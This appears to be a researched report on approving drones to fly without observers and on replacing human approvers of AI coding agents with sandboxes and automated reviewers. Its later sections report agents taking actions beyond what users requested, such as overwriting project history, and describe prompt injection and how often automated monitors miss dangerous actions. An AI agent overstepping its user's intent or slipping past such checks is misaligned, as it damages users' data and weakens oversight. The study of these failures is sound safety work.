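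Real near collisions are too rare and dangerous to supply the data for these ratios, so most of the evidence comes from simulation. According to a guide from ASTM (2026), developers may need several flight tests to check their models before they calculate the ratios. Each combination of sensor, drone and airspace also needs its own assessment, according to NRC Canada's *Transport Canada Airborne Detect and Avoid Flight Trials 2022/2023* (2024). A camera that does well on a slow drone over flat farmland could do badly on a fast one among hills.

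### Europe scores the flight first

The FAA wants stronger evidence for riskier flights. Under its guidance for evaluators, an applicant's own statement and data might be enough for a low-risk test at one location. A medium-risk operation should meet an industry standard, and a third party should check the system's performance. A high-risk operation may need certified equipment. According to the guidance, risk generally falls with distance from people, property and controlled airspace, but it gives no formula for assigning a risk level.

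European authorities commonly use a more structured method, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation regulators developed. The operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and a parachute can lower this class. The operator also assigns an air risk class from "a" (other aircraft are very unlikely) to "d" (the greatest risk). Flying only in certain places or at certain times can lower the air risk class. The remaining air risk determines how well the drone must detect and avoid other aircraft.

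A table combines the two classes into a level from I to VI. A one-metre drone following a power line below 500 feet over thinly populated farmland would typically have ground class 3 and air class b, which gives level II. Over a town, it might have ground class 5 and air class c, which gives level IV. Flying above 500 feet over the same farmland could also raise it to level IV, because more aircraft fly at that height.

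The level determines how strictly the operator must meet objectives in areas such as training, maintenance and the drone's design, and how strong the evidence must be. At the lower levels, the operator can declare that it meets some objectives without providing evidence. Higher levels require test results or other supporting evidence, and the most demanding objectives need an independent check.

A SORA level therefore directly affects the proof an operator must provide, while a railway's grade of automation does not do so by itself. The national aviation authority must still approve the operation. The method helps operators predict what the authority will want and makes it harder for two officials to treat similar flights differently. But the classes are broad, and a score based on an old population map would be wrong even if the operator used the table carefully. The FAA's approach is more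 flexible about unusual safeguards but leaves applicants with more uncertainty.

SORA's scores depend on what the drone could hit, not on how much of the flight is automated. An operator can need less evidence to fly a fully automatic drone over an empty field than to fly a manually piloted one over a town.

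## How has drone approval worked as single waivers give way to a general rule?

In January 2021 the FAA first allowed a company to fly drones out of sight with none of its staff on site. By December 2025 the agency had granted more than 1,000 waivers for flights beyond line of sight, according to GAO. A year later it had not issued the general rule intended to replace most of these individual decisions.

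### From observers to empty sites

American drone rules have tended to begin as exceptions. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) traces them from individual exemptions in 2014 to Part 107, the general rule for small drones, in 2016. The agency calls its method "crawl-walk-run", meaning that small early operations provide the data for larger ones. Rules for flights beyond visual line of sight have followed the same path more slowly.

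American Robotics, the company approved in 2021, keeps its drone in a weatherproof box, from which it takes off by itself to survey the surrounding land. The approval covered flights below 400 feet at a few rural sites. An acoustic system listened for approaching aircraft in place of an observer, and a pilot supervised remotely.

In August and September 2023, the FAA let four more companies fly without observers. Phoenix Air Unmanned wanted to inspect power lines and pipelines, UPS Flight Forward and Zipline to deliver packages, and uAvionix to test its own equipment.

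In May 2024, the FAA let Amazon stop using observers for its drone deliveries in College Station, Texas, after the company demonstrated its onboard detection system to FAA inspectors with real aeroplanes, helicopters and a hot-air balloon nearby. In July 2024, the FAA allowed several companies to fly drones out of sight in the same airspace in North Texas, with a traffic-management service to keep them apart. McNabb (2025) describes this as a first for both the industry and the agency in *FAA Makes Significant BVLOS Progress, But Critical Gaps Remain*, which summarises an audit released in June 2025 by the Transportation Department's inspector general.

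The auditors found that the wait for a drone company's air carrier certificate had fallen from an average of two and a half years to between six and eight months. The FAA has also begun using AI to process Part 107 waivers.

The FAA appears to have granted waivers much faster after October 2024. By then, the inspector general had counted 190 for flights beyond visual line of sight, held by 134 operators, or about two a month since Part 107 took effect in August 2016. GAO counted more than 1,000 by December 2025. If the two counts are comparable, the FAA granted about 58 a month over those 14 months. The two offices may have counted differently, but the gap is wide enough that the pace almost certainly rose. These figures don't show whether officials examined each application as closely as before. They may not have needed to if many of the new applications described the same kind of flight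 and raised the same few questions.

### How many flights had nobody watching?

In the audit's best-known figures, "approvals" for operations beyond line of sight rise from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023. These most likely count the flights or operations that the FAA allowed. They can't be waivers, since the FAA had granted only 190 by late 2024, and a handful of carrier certificates and some exemptions would not make up the difference. Unmanned Airspace's *Inspector General says FAA could improve BVLOS programme goals and data* also uses the word "approvals" but mentions a forecast of over one million by 2027, which is plausible for flights but far too high for official decisions. If the figures do count flights or operations, flying out of sight grew about 22-fold in three years.

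Many of these flights took place under BEYOND, a programme in which the FAA works with state, local and tribal governments and drone companies. It began in October 2020 to move from waivers to established rules. By the end of its first phase in 2024, participants had made 70,563 flights, 48,383 of them beyond line of sight. The Department of Transportation says the programme provided "critical real-world operational and safety data" for the coming rule.

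The data are less useful than the totals suggest, because a visual observer was watching for other aircraft on nearly all of the flights. The auditors looked at a slightly smaller set of more than 44,000 flights beyond line of sight. According to FAA records, operators made fewer than 763 of these, or under 2%, without an observer.

Suppose that none of the programme's 48,383 flights beyond line of sight ended in a collision with another aircraft. By the usual statistical rule for trials with no failures, we could then be 95% confident that the collision rate was below 3 ÷ 48,383, or about one in 16,000 flights. At a million flights a year, that limit would allow about 62 collisions. Only about 763 of the flights had no observers, so the limit for such flights would be one in 254, or nearly 4,000 collisions a year at the same volume. The true rate is surely far lower than either limit, but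 a safety argument for removing observers would need other evidence to show it.

Even the 2% figure is doubtful. The FAA had recorded one operator's flights as having an observer, but the operator told the auditors it had used none. Two participants made 95% of BEYOND's flights beyond line of sight, so if the misrecorded flights were among theirs, the true share without an observer could be much higher.

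The FAA's other partnership programmes recorded 85,753 flights, 94% of them beyond line of sight and none without an observer. UPS Flight Forward took part in those programmes and had been allowed to fly without observers since 2023. The record could be right, because a company may keep its observers after it gets permission to remove them. But the FAA could not rely on its own data about whether observers were present, which is the most important fact about these flights for a regulator deciding if observers are necessary.

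The FAA requires operators to submit monthly flight reports as a condition of approval for complex flights beyond line of sight. But according to the auditors, the agency entered some data by hand, did not combine the records of its different offices and made little use of them in writing the rule. This casts some doubt on the Department's claim that BEYOND's data informed the rule, although officials can learn from a programme without analysing all its flights.

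GAO's *Drones* had already recommended a formal process for learning lessons from drone integration. The FAA replied in January 2024 that it was developing one that would cover waiver reviews and the BEYOND program. The inspector general's seven recommendations included a single searchable store of flight data and a better way to check that data. The FAA agreed with all seven and planned to carry them out by 31 May 2026.

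Removing observers also proved hard in BEYOND. One target was for each of the eight lead participants to make eight flights beyond line of sight in a month without an observer, then increase the number in later months. Three partially met it. Half of the participants said the FAA's targets didn't suit their goals, and all eight blamed technological problems and the lack of systems for managing drone traffic.

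### The case for a general rule

Drone companies complained about the permissions themselves, as well as the cost of observers. *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the drone industry association AUVSI, says a "patchwork of waivers and exemptions" limited growth and slowed innovation. Lisa Ellman, who runs the Commercial Drone Alliance, said in May 2025 that operators "feel the consequences of no action every day", according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. Both groups represent companies that would gain from easier approval. But NAPA (2025), a study by the National Academy of Public Administration, also found that regulation often can't keep pace with drones, because companies develop them in months or years instead of decades.

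A waiver has safety advantages because an official can examine the hazards of a particular route, and a mistake in the conditions affects only one operator. If something goes wrong, the FAA can tighten the next waiver without changing the law. With a general rule, companies know the requirements before they design a drone, and officials can spend more time on risky operations, but a mistake in the rule affects everyone who relies on it.

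A general rule also takes longer to write than a waiver takes to decide. The FAA began work on a rule for flights beyond line of sight in 2021 and had not finished by December 2026, while it aims to decide each waiver application within 90 days. Now that the FAA grants waivers faster, speed is a weaker argument for a general rule than it was in 2023. A stronger argument is that Part 107 waivers cannot cover many flights companies want to make, such as carrying other people's parcels for payment or using drones that weigh 55 pounds or more.

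### What Part 108 would change

The FAA (2025) proposed the new rule on 7 August 2025. Most of it would become Part 108 of the aviation regulations. The FAA calls it "performance-based", meaning it mainly specifies what operators must achieve and leaves them some choice of equipment.

According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms), including their load. They would fly at or below 400 feet from sites with controlled access. Operators would need either a permit or a certificate. Permits would cover lower-risk work, with limits on fleet size, drone weight and the scope of the operation, and the FAA expects to issue them promptly. Larger, heavier or faster operations would need a certificate, which the FAA would grant only after a thorough review of the proposed operation. It would also require these operators to have a training programme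 and a safety management system, as Britain does of its railways.

Operators would no longer each have to justify an exception to the line-of-sight rule, but they would still need permission for each area. They would have to give the FAA the area's boundaries, the rough number of daily flights, and the places for take-off, landing and loading. They would also need adequate radio coverage and a procedure for when they lose contact with a drone.

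The proposal divides the ground below into five categories by population density, with stricter requirements where more people live. Drones could fly over people but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. In the densest category, which covers the centres of large cities, and in the controlled airspace around busy airports, a drone would have to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position.

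Certified operators would need an operations supervisor, responsible for safety, security and staff training, and flight coordinators, who would oversee the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate. Since the drones would normally fly themselves, a flight coordinator would work more like a controller on an unattended metro than like a pilot.

Workload could be a problem if each coordinator oversees many drones. Suppose one person watches 20 drones, and each needs three minutes of attention once every ten hours. The coordinator would deal with two problems an hour, and about one in ten would arrive while they were still busy with another. This assumes that problems occur independently, but a sudden storm could affect all 20 drones at once. The FAA proposes to judge plans for flying several drones case by case, so these plans would still need individual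 review under a general rule.

Manufacturers would take over part of the work of proving safety. A manufacturer would test its design against industry consensus standards, set the drone's flight limits, and declare to the FAA that the design complies. The drone would not need a traditional airworthiness certificate. Every operator using that model could then rely on the same evidence, much as several railways can reuse the safety case for one obstacle detector.

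The weakness of this arrangement is that manufacturers help write the consensus standards and would also carry out the tests. Its safety depends on how closely the FAA checks the standards before accepting them, and how closely it checks the declarations afterwards. The automated data services that would help keep drones apart have a similar weakness. The FAA would approve and regulate the providers, but an operator could be its own provider, so one company could run both the drones and the service that separates them from other traffic.

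For the company with 40 kilometres of power line, a permit could be much simpler than a waiver. It would buy a drone whose manufacturer had already made an accepted declaration, then apply for permission to survey the area. The company would no longer have to prepare the whole argument about detection and avoidance on its own. Its drone might also no longer have to give way to the crop-spraying plane.

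### Who has to get out of the way?

Under Part 107, a drone gives way to every other aircraft. The proposal set out in FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) would give drones flying under Part 108 "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would still have to yield to a crewed aircraft that was broadcasting its position by ADS-B or an approved alternative, taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in Class B or C airspace around a busy airport, or flying over an area in the densest population category.

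A crop duster flying over farmland without a transmitter fits none of these exceptions, so its pilot would have to give way to the power company's drone. Responsibility for noticing the other aircraft and turning away would pass from the drone's operator to a pilot who works for somebody else and may not know the drone is there.

If the drone and the plane approach each other at 82 metres a second, as in the earlier example, and that pilot first notices the drone at 400 metres, the pilot has less than five seconds to recognise it and turn. Part 108 drones would carry lights, which should help. They would also broadcast their identity and position through a system called Remote ID, but FAA officials told GAO that the agency had not designed it for crewed aircraft to detect drones. A researcher GAO interviewed had found that the range of Remote ID beacons varies greatly, even among those that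 meet the FAA's standards.

The FAA wants to replace "looking out of plexiglass windows for collision avoidance" with electronic detection between aircraft. Its strategy report describes a future airspace that is no longer designed to accommodate the least equipped users. A crewed aircraft would keep its priority by carrying a transmitter, and the FAA hopes a cheap portable device will let even balloons and gliders do so. The agency considered requiring ADS-B for all crewed aircraft below 500 feet but did not propose it because of the cost and burden.

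The portable devices were not ready when the FAA published its proposal. The agency had already written standards for a simpler position beacon, but nobody made it, partly because of the cost. When the FAA tested portable ADS-B devices in 2024, the signal depended on where in the cockpit the pilot put the device, which way it faced and how the aircraft was built. These losses can multiply, so if each factor halves the signal, only an eighth remains.

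A device might also fail without the pilot noticing. The pilot would then assume that drones were giving way, while a drone's operator would not see the aircraft. When the FAA reopened the proposal for comments in January 2026, it asked whether existing devices could warn their users of a fault.

More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed right of way. In *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule*, the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) objects that the FAA has shifted the burden of avoiding collisions "squarely onto aircraft with human pilots aboard". AOPA says the objectors include pilots who fight fires, spray crops and fly ambulances, along with balloonists and parachutists. They point out that right-of-way rules have traditionally depended on how well an aircraft can manoeuvre. A balloonist can do little to avoid a drone coming from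 the side.

Other commenters objected to requiring drones to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position over cities and near airports, because they thought the equipment was too expensive and not proven enough. Some wanted every low-flying aircraft to carry a transmitter, which they called the only workable answer. A smaller group thought drone companies should cover more of the cost because they are the newcomers.

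In 2022, an advisory committee recommended that crewed aircraft without transmitters yield to drones. The FAA told GAO that this did not account for the limitations of low-flying aircraft without ADS-B, or for police and defence flights that switch it off. Much of the FAA's own proposal has the same problem. A police helicopter flying low over a small town with its transmitter off would usually have to avoid a drone, even though its pilot may be busy watching the ground.

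In most encounters, the drone's operator seems better placed to avoid a collision. The operator knows where the drone is and can fit sensors to it, and an abrupt manoeuvre endangers nobody on board. The FAA's approach is easier to defend close to structures such as power lines, where requiring drones to detect every aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position might cost a lot for little gain. But the proposed priority would apply well beyond such places.

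### A rule that may arrive before the equipment

In February 2026, GAO examined the FAA's plans for aircraft and drones to share their positions with each other, which ADS-B doesn't allow for most drones. It found that the FAA had described the goal but not who would do what or by when. The stated purpose of one FAA planning document is to "start the conversation on who will be responsible for what". GAO recommended specific actions, with clear roles and technical milestones, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

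Congress wants an integrated plan for the future airspace by May 2027, and the FAA expects the first parts of the new system to be working around 2035. If Part 108 takes effect in 2027, drones could fly routinely under it for about eight years before those first parts are working. During that time they would depend mainly on ADS-B, with extra sensors where the rule requires them or operators add them.

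The FAA has missed several deadlines for the rule. Congress told it to publish a proposal by 16 September 2024, and it did so almost 11 months late. A presidential order of June 2025 set a 240-day deadline for the final version. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, counts from the order and gives the date as 1 February 2026, while DLA Piper (2025) counts from the proposal and gives 2 April. The FAA missed both dates. DroneXL blames the delay on the dispute over right of way.

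The FAA sent its final text to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs on 10 July 2026 (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). On 3 December, four days before the deadline set by Congress, AVweb reported that the office was still reviewing it. The government had not published the text when it went for review, so the final rule could differ from the proposal, including on right of way. Industry officials expect the published rule to be only a starting point for large commercial operations, Aviation Week's *Waypoint* reported in November.

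### Two crashes in the rain and two into a crane

Approval for a drone to fly without observers depends on evidence about a particular design in particular surroundings, and both can change afterwards. Two pairs of accidents show how this happened with Amazon's MK30 delivery drone after the FAA approved it for flights beyond line of sight in autumn 2024.

That December, two MK30s crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, citing records from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), that the drones' lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, had given false readings. The software registered the drones as landed when they were still roughly 200 feet up and cut power to their propellers.

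According to Bloomberg, a software update had made the lidar more likely to misread rain. The MK30 also lacked the underside switches that closed when Amazon's previous model touched the ground. Amazon disputed that keeping the switches would have prevented the crashes. It suspended deliveries in January 2025, changed the software and resumed about two months later.

A missing backup makes later updates riskier, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the lidar falsely reports a landing on one flight in 10,000, and a switch sticks in the closed position equally rarely. If the software cuts the power only when both report a landing, and the faults are independent, it wrongly cuts the power once in 100 million flights. If an update then makes the lidar's false reports a hundred times more common in rain, the software wrongly cuts the power on one in a million rainy flights with the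 switch, and one in a hundred without it.

Amazon left the switches out when it designed the new model, so the FAA could have considered their absence before approving it. The software update apparently came later. A company reviewing that update alone might have thought it minor, because it changed how the drone handled readings from an existing sensor. The additionality criterion in the European railway regulation guards against judging changes one at a time. Amazon could have applied the same reasoning by asking what else would stop the propellers from shutting off in flight if the updated software was wrong.

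Testing at least revealed the fault at a closed site rather than over people's homes. But both drones crashed in the same rain, which shows how little a second drone with the same software adds to safety. Two human pilots might have reacted differently from each other to a strange reading.

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s making deliveries from Tolleson, Arizona, hit the same construction crane, one shortly after the other. The NTSB and the FAA opened investigations. Amazon said its own review found no fault in the drones or the technology supporting them, and it resumed flights within days. It also introduced extra visual inspections of the area for moving obstacles such as cranes.

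If Amazon's account is right, the equipment worked as designed, but the drones still flew into a crane that had appeared on their route after the company planned the flights. A pilot or observer standing nearby would probably have noticed it, even if no one had listed checking for new cranes as a duty. Amazon's response restored some of that human observation. A person who saw the first drone hit the crane would not have sent another along the same path, so the second collision also shows the need for a quick way to stop a fleet.

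These four crashes are useful for checking how the proposed rule would handle design and software changes. Judging how safe delivery drones are overall would also require knowing how many flights they made in similar conditions. Under the rule, manufacturers would have to keep records of each design's configuration and its safety in service, and data service providers would have to record software revisions. Operators would report any loss of control, unplanned landing or property damage above $500. After a crash in the rain, investigators could find out which software version the drone was using, and the manufacturer could warn every operator using it.

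Records would not prevent the first crash after a bad update. To prevent it, the manufacturer would have to test the new version in rain before releasing it, even if the old version had passed. Operators would also have to identify hazards along their routes and read official notices to pilots, but they would learn of a crane from a notice only if somebody had filed one. A survey from the day of approval could be out of date within a week on a route through a growing suburb.

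## What does a human approver do for an AI agent, and what could replace them?

Railways learned how much metro drivers did only by listing their functions, then interviewing them and watching them work. An engineer who approves an AI agent's commands may also do more than is apparent, though her job seems much simpler because she reads a line of text and clicks a button. Feng and colleagues start from the user's role rather than a list of functions, which shows how much a person does for an agent but not which safety functions they perform.

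### Five roles for the user

They illustrate their five levels with a single request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level and role | How the work proceeds | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises reports on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
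| 2. Collaborator | They share a plan, and the user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading | The user can take over any step |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | The user can give detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
| 4. Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | The user approves consequential actions and can set the conditions for asking |
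| 5. Observer | The agent writes the whole report alone, and the user can read its logs | An emergency off switch |

The agent has the same abilities in every row because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) instead treats autonomy as an agent's capacity to operate without outside guidance. By that definition, a better model could count as more autonomous even if its user still checked every step. Feng and colleagues' definition is more useful for deciding whether to remove a person, because the level of autonomy rises when the person does less.

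The name "approver" can mislead, because an engineer who accepts or refuses every command is using a level 1 control, even if her agent also plans its own work, as agents do at higher levels. At level 4, she would see only the actions that the agent, or a rule she wrote beforehand, had flagged as consequential. The agent or the rule must therefore recognise a consequential action before she can judge it, and Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent could do this reliably.

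"Observer" is even more confusing for anyone who knows about drones. A drone's visual observer watches the sky as a safeguard, and a company needs the FAA's permission to fly out of sight without one. Feng's observer is the person at the highest level of autonomy, who can read the logs and switch the agent off but can't correct it and doesn't have to be watching.

Developers have had trouble with the levels too. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tried them in a pilot survey, but participants found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

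Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by running it on test tasks with no user, then gradually adding user involvement until it completes enough of them. This measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, not how much supervision it needs to avoid harm. A coding agent that finished every task but deleted some customer records could still be rated level 5. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's impact and oversight from the code that runs it, without running the agent. An inspector could use this method to confirm that an approval step exists, but not to find out whether anybody reads the approval prompts.

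### A scale that ties levels to controls

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses Feng's levels to help decide which controls an agent should have. Levels 1 and 2 point to low risk, levels 3 and 4 to medium and level 5 to high. The framework's user also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much it can do, how many people it could affect and whether anyone can reverse its actions. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so low scores on other dimensions can't offset a serious danger.

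The recommended controls for low-risk agents include documentation, basic human oversight and audit logs. Medium-risk agents also get controls such as a kill switch and closer monitoring, and high-risk agents get measures such as third-party validation. The framework is voluntary, like Feng's proposed autonomy certificates.

Removing the human approver may not change an agent's risk tier. Suppose a coding agent asks for approval before every action but can permanently delete data. It scores 1 for autonomy and 3 for reversibility, so it is already in the high-risk tier. When its owner turns off the approval step, the autonomy score rises to 3 but the tier stays the same. A company that looked only at the tier would find no new controls to add, even though the agent had just lost a safety function. Under the framework, however, users should reassess an agent if its capabilities, tools or deployment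 context change, and a careful company would treat the approver's removal as a change of context.

### A function table for a coding agent

Listing what a human approver does shows what is lost when the approver is removed. The table below is an illustration, not an industry standard. In its example, an engineer at first approves every action a coding agent takes, and later the agent works overnight while everyone on the team is asleep.

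| Function | Who does it with approval | Who does it overnight | Possible technical replacement | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the scope | Engineer, as work proceeds | Engineer, in writing the evening before | Sandbox and permission rules | Failed attempts to get past the limits on this particular set-up |
| Check irreversible actions | Engineer | System | Automated reviewer, or a queue that holds such actions until morning | Miss rates on real actions, including ones that look routine |
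| Spot hostile instructions | Engineer, in part | System | Scanner for incoming text, and limits on sending data out | Attacks by testers who know how the defence works |
| Notice drift from the task | Engineer | System, then engineer in the morning | Automated comparison of actions with the written task | Share of planted errors caught, and how soon |
| Stop the agent | Engineer | System | Limits on time, spending and refused actions | Drills showing that a sudden stop leaves files and databases usable |
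| Undo damage | Engineer | Engineer in the morning, with system help | Version control, and backups the agent can't reach | Timed recovery of everything the agent can change |
| Answer for the result | Engineer and employer | A named person and the employer | None | A log from which that person can reconstruct the night |

When the engineer approves each command, she can set the scope as she goes, because she can refuse a command that is technically allowed but isn't what she had in mind. When the agent runs overnight while she is away, the system has only what she wrote down. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between what an agent is allowed to do and what its user intended.

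A sandbox is an isolated part of a computer with limited access to files and networks. It works rather like the fence along an unattended railway. If the agent can't reach the customer records, nobody has to watch for attempts to delete them. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the AI company Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut the number of approval prompts in its coding agent, Claude Code, by 84%. But the protection depends on how the sandbox is configured. If the only copy of the records is inside, the sandbox doesn't protect them from the agent.

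Irreversible actions seem to be rare. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, and classified 0.8% of them, such as sending an email to a customer, as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions overnight would take about eight irreversible ones. It could hold those eight for the engineer to review in the morning, but any work that depended on them would have to wait.

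They are hard to recognise. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a Python set-up script. The command looks routine, but the script can contain any code, so a person or program that reads only the command can't tell what it will do.

Hostile instructions are even harder for an approver to catch. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file, hoping that an agent will follow them. The engineer may see only the resulting command. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. It also cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Human approvers may therefore never have been good at catching these attacks, and a team that replaced them would need something much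 better.

Approvers may mostly catch agents drifting from what the developer wanted. Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers who use coding agents why they step in. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than the developer requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. If a team replaced its approver with a filter for dangerous commands, most of these problems would go uncorrected until somebody read the results.

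An agent can also ask for help when it notices that it is uncertain. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This helps only if somebody is there to answer. Overnight, the agent has to guess, wait or work on something else, and the team should decide beforehand which it prefers.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a rule for stopping an agent. In auto mode, an automated reviewer takes over the approvals. If it refuses three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and asks the user. If no user is present, the system ends the process instead, which prevents further actions but doesn't guarantee a safe state.

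An engineer can easily undo changes to code under version control, which keeps every earlier version of a file. Version control can't undo a sent email or a change to data on another company's server. The engineer also has to notice that something is wrong, and passing tests are weak evidence that the code is correct. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) counted 6,973 patches for Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed their tests. Stricter checks rejected 1,162 of them, or one in six.

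Equipment can take over every function in the table except answering for the result. The engineer or her employer still has to explain to a customer what happened to the records, and needs a log of the agent's actions to do so. Only 20% of the developers in Wu's survey said they logged or audited agent actions.

### How carefully do people approve?

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users accept 93% of approval prompts. Careful users would do the same if 93% of the proposed actions were sensible, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging them would require knowing how many harmful actions they approve, which the acceptance rate doesn't measure.

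Developers' own accounts are more worrying. In Wu's survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. By type of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference was too small to be statistically reliable.

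Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve actions faster. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than other developers did. The participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the percentages may not apply to developers in general. But the results give little reason to expect that a warning or a training course would be enough to make approvers more careful.

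Developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without careful checking, including destructive commands. Perhaps people check better when they have something specific to look at, which prompts often don't provide. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems and found that failures in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect of the command clear (some reports involved both). These reports can't show how often approval works, because they cover only problems.

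People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study of Claude Code, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they did so in over 40%. Over a similar range, users went from interrupting the agent in 5% of turns (the stretches of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop) to about 9%.

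Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, a technology news site, emphasised instead that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers. If experienced users also let the agent do more in each turn, they might interrupt less often per action than beginners. The study doesn't show whether their interruptions come in time to prevent harm, and it covers only one company's product in late 2025 and early 2026. This kind of supervision also requires somebody to be present, so the rising interruption rate is no evidence that agents can safely work overnight, when nobody approves or interrupts.

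*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment that can show more directly what approvers miss. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent. The agent took 18 actions in a simulated day, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, another relied on an AI model to review them, and a third wrote rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be set to "allow", "ask" or "never".

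The group with rules blocked the least. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the agent's requests. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. An "ask" rule would leave the agent waiting overnight, so a team writing rules for unattended work has to choose "allow" or "never".

Yan's figures also allow a rough estimate of how well the other two groups did. At four rules each, 140 rules means 35 participants, who together faced 245 excessive actions and let through 148, or about 60%. People who approved every action blocked 20 percentage points more, so they let through roughly 40%, compared with roughly 46% for the AI reviewer. The margins of error in the study's comparisons are more than 11 points either way, so the study can't show whether the people or the model did better. Some participants may also have approved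 actions they hadn't asked for because they liked them.

### How much do automated reviewers miss?

The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode is an AI model that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't review harmless steps, such as reading a file, or edits inside the project that version control can reverse. For all other actions, a fast first stage allows or flags each one. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions and decides whether to block them.

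Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions.

| Test set | What it measures | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent went too far | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

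The second stage makes the reviewer usable, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. In a night of 1,000 actions, both stages together would wrongly block about four. The first stage alone would wrongly block about 85, so the session would reach its limit of 20 refusals and end after roughly 235 actions. A team could use the first stage alone only for irreversible actions, where losing a few hours to a wrong refusal is better than risking the data.

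The 17% figure is the most relevant to removing an approver, because it comes from actions that agents actually attempted. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. The set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so the figure doesn't measure how well the reviewer would catch what people miss. Anthropic also adjusted the first stage using the same 52 cases, so the results may be better than they would be on new cases.

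In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite the project's history to do so. The user would know that she hadn't meant that.

The reviewer doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it reads. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the contents so that hidden instructions can't reach the reviewer. A separate scanner checks the contents for such instructions before the agent reads them, but Anthropic doesn't report how often it misses them. Withholding this material also leaves the reviewer with less information. It might stop the agent from deleting the folder of customer records because deletion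 is risky and nobody asked for it, but it wouldn't have the information that no other copy existed.

Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than running with no checks but doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. The company tested its own product, and the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since surpassed. A better model might judge consent more accurately, but it would have the same information.

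### If the checker is weak, does removing her matter?

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But people are poor at watching for rare events, and they lose the skills they would need to take over. An approver who has clicked "yes" 300 times today is in much the same position. The argument for removing her is that if she no longer reads the prompts, her team loses almost no safety without her, and may gain some because colleagues will stop assuming that somebody has checked.

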